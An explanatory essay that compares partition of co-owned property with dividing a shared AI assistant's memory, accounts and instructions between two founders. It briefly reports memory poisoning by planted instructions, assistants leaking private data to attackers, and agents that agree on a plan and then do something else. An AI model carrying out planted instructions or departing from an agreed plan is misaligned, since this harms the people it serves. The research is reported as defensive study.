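Bugg thought each embryo was as unique as a person, so giving each owner one of the two might not divide them equally. The clinic had graded one 6.4AY and the other 6.4BY. A doctor testified that their chances of producing a child were very close, but Ms. Heidemann wanted the 6.4AY embryo if she could have only one.

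A court dividing land can make up for unequal parcels by ordering a payment between the owners, called owelty, but it needs a price to set the payment. Ms. Heidemann proposed valuing the embryos at what it cost to create and store them. Bugg objected that this cost covered a whole round of treatment, including the two embryos the couple had already used, and did not reflect differences in viability. Mr. Heidemann had testified that the embryos were "individually priceless".

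Bugg added that the partition statutes call for a licensed real estate appraiser, who would not know how to value an embryo. This argument is weak, because Virginia courts have partitioned household goods that included a guitar, which such an appraiser would not know how to value either. His better reasons for refusing a sale were that the doctor testified to a consensus in the field against buying and selling embryos, and that Bugg could find no case in the country in which a court had ordered such a sale.

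Giving each of them one embryo would not have settled the dispute anyway, because Mr. Heidemann wanted to avoid having another child with his former wife, and she might have had one even with a single embryo. Partition is based on the assumption that once owners have separate parts, neither has much reason to care what the other does with theirs.

The dismissal effectively left Mr. Heidemann with a veto, because neither party could remove the embryos without the other's agreement or a court order. Virginia's divorce courts can avoid this result. In *Jessee v. Jessee* (2021), the Court of Appeals of Virginia approved an approach that follows the couple's agreement, if they have one, and otherwise weighs their interests. A judge can consider whether the person who wants the embryos could have biological children another way, and the burden on the person who does not want to become a genetic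 parent. The trial judge in that case had given the embryo to the wife without making her pay for it, because it had no market value.

Bugg declined to borrow this test because the partition statutes provide their own remedies, and he left the legislature to fill the gap. A Virginia bill would have required couples, before treatment, to sign a contract covering what happens to their embryos if they divorce (Virginia Public Access Project, 2025). The bill had failed in committee a month before his ruling (Open States, *A Bill to amend the Code of Virginia*, 2025).

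### Dogs, auctions and taking turns

A court cannot divide a dog, but it can let the owners bid for it. Karen Callahan and Joseph Nelson bought Tucker, a Goldendoodle, while they were dating. They separated in 2022, and Nelson kept the dog. In *Callahan v. Nelson* (2025), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that Callahan was entitled to partition, because the law treats dogs as personal property and the two might otherwise remain co-owners indefinitely.

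Nelson wanted the judge to choose the better home for Tucker. When a couple divorces, Delaware judges can consider a pet's well-being, including each spouse's ability to care for it, attachment to it and time spent looking after it. A veterinary behaviorist testified that Tucker was anxious and unusually attached to Nelson, but she had examined him only once and relied mainly on Nelson's account. David found that both owners loved the dog and would care for him, and ordered an auction open only to the two of them. An auction is now the presumption for co-owned pets in her court, though a judge can depart from it, particularly to protect the animal from harm.

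This protects the owner who does not have the pet. Callahan had not seen Tucker for over three years, and a test based on attachment would tend to reward whoever kept the dog during the lawsuit.

In *Karen Callahan v. Joseph Nelson* (2026), Callahan asked for open bidding, but David approved a single sealed bid from each owner. David reasoned that in an open auction the richer owner could stop just above the other's limit, while sealed bids would encourage both to offer their highest price at once.

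When co-owners bid for a thing that cannot be divided, the price can depend on the form of bidding and on what they know about each other. Suppose Nora and Paul co-own a dog, and sole ownership is worth $10,000 to her and $6,000 to him. The higher bidder keeps the dog and pays the other the amount of the bid. Nora should bid no more than $5,000, because above that price she would do better to give up the dog and receive the same sum. Paul's limit is $3,000 for the same reason. In open bidding, he would receive about $3,000. With sealed bids, he would receive $5,000 if Nora bid her limit, but only slightly more than $3,000 if she guessed his limit correctly and bid just above it.

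Sealed bids don't remove the advantage of wealth either, since a richer owner can afford to bid more. Nelson's side had complained that Callahan had more money, but Nelson won. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Boyfriend Wins Tucker the Goldendoodle in Sealed Bid Auction* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the price.

Eight states, including Delaware, let divorce courts consider a pet's interests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whose Dog Is That?*, and no state has a similar statute for unmarried couples. In a California divorce, a judge may give a pet to one spouse or to both jointly after considering its care, which includes food, veterinary treatment, safe shelter and protection from cruelty (FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*). In British Columbia, a judge can give the pet to one spouse but cannot order the spouses to share it, according to the Provincial Court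 of British Columbia's *What you need to know about family pets*.

A court can order unmarried co-owners to take turns with a pet they agreed to share. Brett Lyman and Sasha Lanser split the cost of a Pomeranian, Teddy Bear, and agreed to share him equally if they ever separated. They did so for several months after their breakup, until Lanser cut off contact. In *Brett Lyman vs. Sasha Lanser* (2024), the Massachusetts Appeals Court held that a judge could order them to exchange the dog every two weeks while the lawsuit continued. The test was whether Lyman was likely to prove the agreement and whether money could make up for losing the dog's company. The court did not have to decide which home was better.

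Lawyers call an arrangement like this partition in time. David cites a 1973 New York case that applied the idea to a rocking chair. Partition in time avoids a forced sale, but each owner goes without the thing part of the time, and they still have to cooperate over handovers. David rejected it for Tucker because neither owner wanted to share him.

### Patents and copyrights

Two people can use an invention at the same time. For a limited period, a patent lets its owners stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Under section 262 of title 35 of the US Code, each joint owner may make, use and sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the profits, unless they have agreed otherwise. Federal courts also let each owner license it to other people.

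Suppose Nora and Paul jointly patent a folding chair hinge. If they fall out, each can make hinges in their own workshop without owing the other anything. They still co-own the patent, but they don't have to work together or wait for a court to sell it.

This independence can be expensive. Suppose a single seller of the hinge would earn $100,000 a year. Nora and Paul could work together and take $50,000 each. If they compete, they may cut their prices until each earns only $30,000. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but the siblings lose $40,000 a year between them.

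Licensing makes the problem worse. Suppose a manufacturer wants permission to use the hinge, and Nora asks for $20,000. Paul can offer the same permission for $15,000 and keep all the money. Nora then has a reason to lower her price to $10,000. Neither can promise the manufacturer an exclusive license, because the other can license a competitor.

Each owner can also obstruct enforcement, since US courts normally require all co-owners to join a lawsuit against an infringer. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical*, a 1998 appeal about a surgical instrument, the defendant obtained a license from a man not named as an inventor on the patent. The court held that he had contributed to two of the patent's 55 claims, the numbered statements that define what it protects, and therefore co-owned the whole patent. The lawsuit failed because he would not join it. Someone who made a small contribution can therefore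 leave the other owners almost unable to enforce a patent against a particular competitor.

The right to use an invention is also worth little to an owner who cannot make anything. If Lena inherits Paul's half and has no workshop, she may prefer a sale. British law protects such an owner somewhat more, because each co-owner can use the invention personally but normally needs the others' consent to license it.

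In the United States, each co-owner of the copyright in a book or song can use the work and grant nonexclusive licenses without the others' consent, but must share the licensing profits with them. An exclusive license of the whole work requires every co-owner's agreement.

If Nora and Paul write a book about furniture and Nora licenses an extract for $20,000, she owes Paul $10,000. If he undercuts her by offering it for $15,000, each receives only $7,500. Unlike with the patent, he therefore has no reason to undercut her. But they have to keep sharing accounts and may argue for decades about what counts as profit. The copyright rule protects the income from their work better than the patent rule does, but separates the owners less completely.

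Neither rule protects a secret. Suppose the siblings also share an unpublished varnish recipe. Both can use it at once, but if Paul posts it online, all of Nora's competitors can use it too. A court can order Paul to pay her, but it cannot make the recipe secret again. Patents don't raise this problem in the same way, because the patent office publishes the invention.

### Three tests for a shared thing

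These cases suggest three tests for how co-owners can separate:

- Can they divide the thing without losing much of its value?
- Can they, or a court, put a price on it and sell it?
- Does one person's use leave less for the others?

| Shared thing | Divide without much loss? | Price and sell? | Does use leave less for others? | Likely way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farm with few owners | Often | Yes | Yes | Division |
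| House | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Buyout or sale |
| Dog | No | Yes, between the owners | Yes | Private auction or agreed turns |
| Frozen embryos | No | No accepted way | Yes | Agreement or a judge's choice |
| Patent | No need to divide it | Yes | Not the use, but often the profits | Separate use |
| Secret recipe | Each owner can keep a copy | Yes, while it stays secret | Not until someone reveals it | Separate use with a duty of secrecy |

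The last test is a sensible place to start, because owners who can all use something at once may not need to divide or sell it. They should also consider profits and secrecy. Nora's hinge works just as well after Paul starts selling his, but she earns less from it. If the thing has separable parts, as software and AI systems often do, the owners may need a different way out for each part.

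## What parts of a shared AI system can be divided?

Suppose two co-founders, Hannah and Felix, run a small design business and share an AI assistant. It drafts proposals, answers customers' emails and remembers what each founder tells it. The founders are its co-principals, which means it is meant to follow instructions from both and neither outranks the other. After two years they decide to stop working together, and both want to keep the assistant.

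The assistant has several layers, which different people control. The model weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and a developer sets them during training. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, the text it is currently working from. Standing instructions apply every time the assistant runs, such as an instruction to write to customers in plain English. Memory is information that the system stores outside the model and reads back later. The founders access all this through an account, and the assistant uses outside resources such as a mailbox or a payment service.

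| Layer | Who usually controls it | Can the founders copy it? | What a split can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider | Only if they hold the files | Nothing, if both can still use the model |
| Running instance | Whoever starts it, on the provider's computers | They can start another | Work in progress, unless they copy the context |
| Standing instructions | Anyone with permission to edit them | Yes, as text | Almost nothing |
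| Memory | The account holder or project owner, within the provider's settings | Often only in part | One founder's notes, and what the two would have taught it later |
| Account and credentials | The provider and the registered user | No, but each can open a new account | History, settings and prepaid time |
| Outside resources | Banks, email hosts and other companies | Documents yes, money and addresses no | Access, for whoever gives it up |

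Instances and instructions are easy to divide, because each founder can start a new instance and paste in the same text. Disputes over outside resources are mostly ordinary business disputes. The founders can split $30,000 in the bank, but only one of them can keep the company's email address.

Permissions and instructions can also outlast the partnership. If Felix's new assistant still has the password to the shared mailbox, it can keep reading Hannah's mail. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes people who redirected an assistant they did not own by planting lasting instructions in its memory. An honest instruction can cause the same trouble. If Felix once told the assistant to copy him on every proposal, Hannah needs to find and delete that instruction.

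### An account is not a share of the model

Most users hold an account under a contract and own no part of the model. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the company owns the service, and users may not share login details, let anyone else use their account or transfer any rights under the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also forbid account sharing and give users access to the service but no ownership of it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* bar several people from using one individual login, so a company needs one for each person.

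Partition does not apply to the model, because the provider owns it. The account is also a poor candidate for partition, since neither founder could transfer it to a buyer. If only Hannah registered the account, only she is the provider's customer, and Felix has probably been breaching its terms by using it, however much of the bill he paid.

Under both companies' terms, users keep their rights in what they type and receive the rights in what the model writes back. But those terms apply only between the user and the provider. They do not determine whether a market report that Felix requested through Hannah's account belongs to him or to her. If the founders' company is the customer, the report probably belongs to that company, and what each founder may take depends on their agreement with it.

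A founder who registers with a company email address takes another risk, because both providers let an organization bring such an account under its business account, where an administrator can see the contents. Under OpenAI's terms, the administrator can also restrict or remove the user's access.

A founder who leaves can still easily get the same model by opening a new account for the price of another subscription, so neither founder has to buy the other out. But the new account won't have the memory that made the old assistant useful.

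### Open-weight models on the founders' own computer

If the founders instead run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, Felix can take a complete copy and Hannah's will work exactly as before. The weights are ordinary files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Both founders still have to follow the developer's license.

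The computer itself is ordinary movable property, so one founder can buy out the other or, in a state such as California, ask a court for partition.

Self-hosting also puts the instructions and memory in files the founders control, so no provider's settings limit what a departing founder can take. But whoever has the computer can copy or delete everything on it before the other founder has a copy.

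### Dividing 1,000 notes

Suppose the assistant's memory holds 1,000 notes. Hannah supplied 400 of them, Felix supplied 350, and 250 came from joint work. The table compares three ways of dividing them.

| Method | Hannah keeps | Felix keeps | Private notes that change hands | Notes lost to both |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Copy everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | Felix gets Hannah's 400, and she gets his 350 | 0 |
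| Sort by source and copy the joint notes | 650 | 600 | None | 0 |
| Sort by source and delete the joint notes | 400 | 350 | None | 250 |

Copying everything keeps both assistants as useful as before, but it is the worst method for privacy. Hannah may have told the assistant about her health or a job offer. Even if Felix could have found those notes while they worked together, he would now have a copy that she could never correct or withdraw.

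Sorting by source protects those notes. Hannah loses 35 percent of the memory and Felix loses 40 percent, though the practical loss may be smaller because some of the notes matter little to the person losing them. Hannah will hardly miss Felix's notes on his own travel plans, but she may miss the one about how their largest customer likes to receive invoices. Felix could release notes of that kind one by one, and if he released 100, Hannah would have 750 notes.

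Deleting the joint notes leaves Hannah with 40 percent of the original memory and Felix with 35 percent. Deletion makes sense for a product plan that neither wants the other to use, but it is wasteful for most notes. Allowing it also lets Felix, who needs the joint notes less, threaten to insist on deletion unless Hannah pays him. Dividing the joint notes as a court divides land, with 125 for each, would be wasteful too, since a second copy costs almost nothing.

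Sorting with copies of the joint notes is therefore the best starting point for most partners, but it depends on accurate labels. Chen and colleagues report that shared assistants sometimes attribute one person's words to another. If the assistant mislabeled 5 percent of the 750 individual notes, about 38 would go to the wrong founder.

A correct label may not show where information came from. Suppose Hannah privately tells the assistant that she is having surgery in June. Felix then asks for a delivery schedule, and the assistant writes one that ends in May "because of Hannah's surgery". The schedule counts as joint work, but it includes information that Hannah gave in private.

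Some researchers deal with this by recording which notes the system used to make each new one. *MAP-Graph* (2026) traces a note back through its sources and compares this with a simpler system that checks only the note's own label. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a design that links each summary to its sources, so erasing a note can also erase everything that depends on it.

That protects Hannah but leaves Felix with fewer notes. If 50 of the 250 joint notes depend on things she said privately and she erases them all, he keeps 550 instead of 600. For the schedule, removing the reason and keeping the date would be better.

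### Memory with separate permissions

Founders who still work together might prefer to restrict who can read each note. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), systems with several AI agents usually either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents the agents from learning from each other.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a compromise with a private store for each user and a shared store for everyone. Each note carries a permanent record of who contributed it, which agents helped make it, which resources they used and when. An agent can read a note on a user's behalf only if both of these conditions hold:

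- The user may currently use every agent that helped make the note.
- The agent now answering may currently reach every resource that went into it.

If Felix loses access to the agent that handles the accounts, his assistant can no longer see the notes that agent helped make. This suits a company removing an employee better than two equal partners separating, because someone has to decide whose permissions to withdraw.

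In one of the experiments, five simulated users asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of their questions overlapped, shared memory reduced searches of the article databases by up to 61 percent compared with separate memories, and answers were slightly more accurate. At the 61 percent rate, work that took 39 searches with a shared memory would take 100 after a split.

Hannah and Felix would probably lose less than that. Both can keep copies of the joint notes, so the extra searches would mostly be for things one of them learns later. Former partners may also ask fewer of the same questions. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested with simulated users and that a language model may occasionally break the rules about what to share.

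A newer design, *AIM* (2026), reduces that last risk by applying the rules before the model sees anything. A search on Felix's behalf cannot return notes marked as Hannah's private ones, so the model cannot leak them. This protection still depends on the system marking the notes correctly.

In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), a shared workspace instead keeps task settings, program code and finished work, but no conversations. If Hannah and Felix had used such a workspace, each could take a copy with much less risk of exposing private remarks, though they would lose any useful detail that appeared only in conversation.

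*GateMem* (2026) tested how well shared assistants keep information separate, using 91 long simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and homes. Its 2,218 test questions checked whether an assistant answered people who were entitled to know, withheld information from those who were not, and stopped revealing what someone had asked it to forget. None of the methods tested did all three well.

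The office results are closest to the founders' situation. Given the whole history, an assistant running GPT-5.4 answered 89.6 percent of legitimate questions properly but failed 33.9 percent of the tests that required it to withhold information. Taking account of each person's permissions when searching the notes cut those failures to 19.9 percent, but also cut proper answers to 76 percent. Later models may do better. Even so, people who are parting have little reason to take this risk, because with two separate stores they do not have to rely on a model to withhold information.

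Separate accounts may not keep users' data apart if the software behind them is shared. Chen and colleagues describe an application that kept two users' data in one temporary store, without distinguishing between the users, even though they ran it in separate sessions.

The review found 118 distinct risks across the 58 studies, including mistakes about who was speaking, leaks between users, poor coordination of group tasks, confusion over authority and damage to relationships. People who shared accounts left out sensitive details, deleted their histories or moved to private accounts because others could read what they typed. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the risks, had only proposed one for another 70, and had none for the remaining 16. These totals show where research is lacking, but not how often the harms occur, and 24 of the risks are supported only by argument,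 without direct evidence.

### What a departing member can keep today

Commercial products offer cruder choices than these research systems. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a member who leaves a shared project loses access to it, including their own chats. Before confirming, they can save a copy of those chats in a new private project. This is a form of sorting by source, but it sorts whole conversations and leaves behind any the other person started. Felix would have to download shared files separately.

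A shared project also has one owner, even if the people using it are equals. If Hannah created it, she can remove Felix or permanently delete the project. If Felix has permission to edit, he can delete files for everyone. Both founders would be wise to make copies before any dispute begins.

They could not divide 1,000 notes in such a project, because ChatGPT does not list what its memory contains. They can only delete conversations they own or, in some cases, move them out of the project.

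According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI also let several people talk to ChatGPT in one conversation, which neither used their personal memories nor added to them. A group that broke up therefore had only a transcript to copy. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody has been able to start or join a new group chat since 9 July 2026, but people can still read their old ones and request an export.

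Business accounts favor the organization over a removed member. According to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, a removed member loses access immediately and their projects pass to a workspace owner, who cannot see the chats and files the member created. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the remaining members keep any projects shared with them but can no longer open the removed person's chats. The organization's Primary Owner can still export those chats, according to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*.

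The person who leaves is in a weaker position. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, members of these plans can export their own chats only if an owner has turned that option on, and the export omits the original files they uploaded. If Hannah is the plan's owner and Felix is an ordinary member, he needs her cooperation to export his chats, even though the two are equals in the business.

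Personal memory is easier to move. A Claude user can ask the assistant to write out its memories word for word, then save the text, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains. Anthropic describes importing memories into Claude as experimental, and Claude may leave out personal details unrelated to work. Google's Gemini accepts chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

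*Memory as Asset* (2026) argues that people should own their AI memories and carry them between services, instead of leaving them on "memory islands" inside one application. Some services can now import memories from others, but an import moves one account's memory to another without separating Hannah's notes from Felix's if the two have been sharing a login.

### Information trained into the weights

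All these methods treat memory as a set of separate notes. Suppose Hannah and Felix had instead used their 1,000 notes to train their open-weight model further. For each note, training slightly adjusts many weights to make the model more likely to produce similar text, and many of the same weights change again with the next note. No particular group of weights therefore contains Hannah's 400 notes, and the file doesn't record whose notes caused which change.

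The founders can still copy the trained model but, as with copying everything, each copy might reproduce the other person's private information. *GateMem* contrasts stored notes with information in a model's weights, which often takes costly retraining to remove. The surest method is to return to the model from before the extra training, then train one copy on the 650 notes Hannah may keep and another on Felix's 600. They can do this only if they still have the original model and the labeled notes. Leaving the notes in memory would have been simpler, as would training a small add-on file for each person and another for joint work.

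Users of a commercial model cannot retrain it, so their main protection is to refuse beforehand to let their data be used for training. Anthropic may train on a consumer's chats unless the user opts out, and even then it may use feedback and chats flagged for safety review. OpenAI may use data from shared projects in personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models only if the owner and every contributor have allowed it. Felix can therefore keep the whole project out of training by switching off one setting. If he waits until he leaves, this will not remove anything a model has already learned from the project.

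## Would separate AI systems settle a disagreement between co-principals?

Hannah and Felix might want separate assistants while still running the business together. Separate assistants would settle disagreements about how each founder likes to work, but not disagreements about something the founders can do only one way, such as how to use the money in the company's bank account.

### The case for splitting

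A shared assistant has to keep track of who said what, who may know what, and whose instruction to follow when two conflict. Developers have mostly trained models to serve one user at a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that the usual chat format has a single "user" role, so messages from several people reach the model as one block of text with names attached. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts 26 models through three simulated workplace tests:

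- In the instruction test, several employees send requests, some of which conflict. The model has to choose which to accept and then carry them out. The score for choosing falls if it accepts a wrong request or rejects a right one.
- In the access test, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. One score measures whether it withholds the information from people who should not have it, and another whether it helps those who should.
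- In the meeting test, the model has to ask people when they are free and find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

These four models had the highest averages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Withholding | Helping | Meetings | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
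| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

The model that was best at arranging meetings still failed one time in five. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's score for withholding information fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, which is worrying for founders who would share an assistant for years. Newer models may do better.

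The instruction test has little bearing on Hannah and Felix's disagreement. It gives every simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10, and the model is supposed to follow the user with the higher level. Hannah and Felix have equal authority as founders, so the model could not settle their disagreement this way. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with explicit policies, "not general preference aggregation". The meeting test gives people equal weight, but they all want the same thing, a time when they can meet.

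Extra tests on four older models come closer to measuring what a split would do. All four were more helpful to people entitled to the information when only one person spoke to them. GPT-5.2's score for helping rose from 60.3 to 99.5. But three of the four, including GPT-5.2, leaked more when they were alone with an attacker. That matters less for founders whose assistants have separate memories, since Felix's assistant cannot leak notes it does not have.

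Removing the competing requests from the instruction test raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Separation therefore seems to help most with privacy and access, and less reliably with carrying out instructions.

### Disagreements that a split can settle

Separate assistants settle the disagreement if both founders can have what they want at the same time. Hannah might want short, blunt criticism of her designs, while Felix wants detailed comments that start with what he did well. If they share one set of instructions, the assistant has to compromise, and both may dislike the result. With two assistants, each founder can write their own instructions and get the feedback they want. A shared assistant with separate settings for each person could do the same, as long as it always knew who was speaking.

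Privacy is similar, because Hannah can tell her own assistant about her surgery without worrying that Felix's assistant will repeat it. Working methods that affect only one person's drafts are similar too, since Hannah's assistant can ask before every change while Felix's works through the night without asking.

| Disagreement | With separate assistants | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| How bluntly to criticize a draft | Each founder chooses | Yes |
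| What to remember about a founder's health | Each assistant keeps its own notes | Yes |
| How cautious a sales forecast should be | Each founder gets a different forecast | Only until they have to set a budget |
| How to answer a customer's complaint | The customer may get two different replies | No |
| When to launch a product | Each assistant puts a different date in the calendar | No |
| How to use shared money | Each assistant can act before the other | No |

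Two forecasts may help the founders see what they disagree about, but they still have to agree on one budget.

### Disagreements about a single outcome

The company has $30,000 in the bank. Hannah wants to spend $20,000 on a printer, and Felix wants to keep at least $15,000 in reserve. The purchase would leave $10,000, so they cannot both get what they want.

If the founders have separate assistants that can both make payments, the outcome depends on which one acts first. Hannah's assistant can buy the printer before Felix notices, or his can first move $15,000 into a savings account. A shared assistant could see both instructions and stop to ask. The founders could instead divide the money, with $15,000 each, but Hannah would be $5,000 short of the printer's price. That would be a partition of the bank account, and it wouldn't require separate assistants, or any assistant at all.

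Separate agents can fail even when their requests are compatible. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents different requests for changes to the same software. In the harder tasks, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests clashed, but a careful programmer could satisfy both. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 did so.

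| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---:|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents working in turn | 54% |
| Two agents working at once, each told that the other exists | 26% |
| Two agents working at once and exchanging messages | 20% |
| Two agents working at once, unaware of each other | 16% |

In 58 percent of the cases where agents working at the same time failed these tasks, each agent's part worked by itself but the parts did not work together. Each agent had done what its principal asked, but the software did not do what both principals wanted.

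Having the agents take turns recovered most of the lost success. This would be too slow for a company with a thousand programmers, but two founders could manage it. The order matters, though, because the second agent overwrote some of the first one's work in 23 percent of handovers on these tasks. The first request worked in only 37 percent of all runs with overwriting, compared with 73 percent of those without it. Showing agents the edit history made overwriting more common, apparently because they often treated another agent's changes as failed attempts at their own task.

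In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with older models. Across 652 pairs of programming tasks, two agents succeeded about 30 percent less often on average than one agent doing both tasks. Some agents agreed on a plan and then did something else.

All these tasks had a solution that satisfied both requests. The dispute over the $30,000 does not, so better coordination alone can't solve it.

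### Two agents and no final authority

Once the founders have separate assistants, the assistants need some way to deal with each other. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol, meaning a shared set of message formats and rules, for agents whose principals have no authority over one another. A program called the coordinator receives the messages and puts them in order. Applied to the bank account, the protocol could work like this:

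1. Hannah's assistant announces that it plans to spend $20,000 from the account. Felix's announces that it plans to set aside $15,000.
2. The coordinator detects that both plans involve the same account and reports a conflict before either assistant moves any money.
3. Each assistant accepts or disputes the other's plan, and they can look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, either can refer the dispute to an arbiter whom the founders chose in advance, such as their accountant.
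5. If nobody resolves it by the deadline, the coordinator freezes the account and rejects new payments.

This would stop the race, but the freeze favors Felix, who wants the money to stay in the account. Hannah needs a decision, and Felix can refuse to compromise, much as Mr. Heidemann could keep the embryos in storage by withholding his consent. The protocol includes a way to eventually force an end to a dispute, but a supplier's discount may have expired by then. Choosing an arbiter who decides quickly would protect Hannah better.

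In one demonstration, three agents planned a family holiday for a father, a mother and a child. The father's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, and the mother's proposed a small hotel on the second. The agents agreed on the hotel for the second day and camping for the third. In a separate test, three agents using the protocol reviewed related pieces of software in 27 seconds. They took 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a person passing messages between them.

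Qian and colleagues ran that comparison only once, and they measured speed, not whether the principals got a fair result. They used Claude for every agent, and agents running on the same model may agree unusually easily. The protocol also assumes an honest coordinator, so if Hannah runs it on her computer, Felix has to trust her.

Separate assistants may also be unequal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with the stronger model paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

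This was a small pilot among volunteers, but it shows a real danger. If Hannah pays for a better model than Felix does, his assistant may keep conceding a little too much without him noticing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals to provide everyone with a basic agent service and to create credentials that let people deal only with agents of similar ability. Two founders could more simply agree to use the same model.

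### What a jointly built agent can gain

There is also a theoretical case for staying with one agent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers how a couple's household robot should compromise between its owners. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may prefer a robot each, which risks "domestic disputes between domestic robots". The paper therefore looks for ways to make a joint system more attractive to both.

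The aim is a Pareto-optimal policy, a plan of action that nobody could change to make one person better off without making the other worse off, each judging by their own beliefs. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest score on this formula:

score = *w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w* is each person's starting weight. *P* is the probability, under that person's beliefs, of what the agent has since observed. *E* is the person's own estimate of how good the action would be for them. The agent therefore gives more weight over time to the person whose predictions turn out better. If two people have the same beliefs, their *P*s are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as in an older rule that the economist John Harsanyi proposed.

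Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake. Its owners, Hannah and Felix, each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Hannah is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Felix is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets a value of 20.

They could instead tell the robot to give Hannah the whole cake if it is red and Felix the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. If their weights are fixed and equal, the robot would not follow the plan, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. The robot does follow it if the weights shift. When the cake is red, for example, Hannah's weight becomes nine times Felix's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 27 and cutting it in half scores only 20.

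The plan is a bet on the color, and Hannah and Felix can't both be right. Each expects to gain from it beforehand, but one of them will end up with nothing, and their combined satisfaction will be 30 instead of 40. Two people with separate robots could make the same bet by contract, if they could enforce it.

The loser then has a reason to leave. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) accept that the benefits depend on both people keeping to the agreement after its hidden bets have been settled. Hannah would never have agreed to the bet if Felix could withdraw as soon as he saw a red cake and insist on half of it. Unrestricted exit can therefore destroy some of the value of sharing an agent, just as it can discourage a co-owner from building a workshop.

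Critch and Russell suggest that a team might one day prefer a jointly controlled office assistant to a personal one for each member. But their model covers people who choose a policy once and then leave the agent alone. Hannah and Felix give their assistant new instructions every day, and Critch and Russell leave that harder problem to future work.

### How the option to leave affects bargaining

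The theory does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Hannah as well as possible and ignores Felix is also Pareto-optimal. The terms Felix will accept depend on what he would have without an agreement with her, which negotiators call his best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

Suppose the shared assistant saves the founders work worth $30,000 a year. If they split, Hannah would keep the account and its joint notes, and her assistant would save her $12,000. Felix would have to start with a new assistant that has no memory of their work, and it would save him $6,000. Staying together is worth $12,000 more than splitting. If they share that gain equally, Hannah gets $18,000 of the benefit and Felix gets $12,000, perhaps by agreeing whose work the assistant does first.

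| Situation | Hannah's benefit | Felix's benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| They split | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| They stay and share the gain equally | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| They stay after Hannah claims that leaving is worth $16,000 to her | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| They stay, but Felix could take copies of the joint notes | $16,000 | $14,000 |

Hannah gains $2,000 by exaggerating how well she would do alone. Critch lists this temptation among the unsolved problems. If she claims more than $24,000, Felix will think there is nothing to gain by staying, and they may split even though both would lose.

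The last row covers the case where copies of the joint notes would raise the value of Felix's own assistant to $10,000. Nobody leaves, but the right to take the notes still increases his share by $2,000. Exit terms therefore also affect people who stay together, just as the threat of a partition sale affects co-owners who never go to court.

### Exit terms that property law suggests

The terms in this part are inferences from property law, not existing legal rules for AI. Founders could put them in a written agreement when they start sharing an assistant, before they know who will want to leave.

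They could begin by requiring notice, perhaps two weeks, before either of them splits the assistant. English joint tenants must give written notice to sever without transferring their share, and the Uniform Act gives relatives time to respond to a request for a sale. Notice would let Felix finish urgent work and find another service. Qian and colleagues' protocol also lets a departing agent state whether its unfinished plans should lapse, pass to someone else or end immediately, which would help avoid abandoned or duplicated orders.

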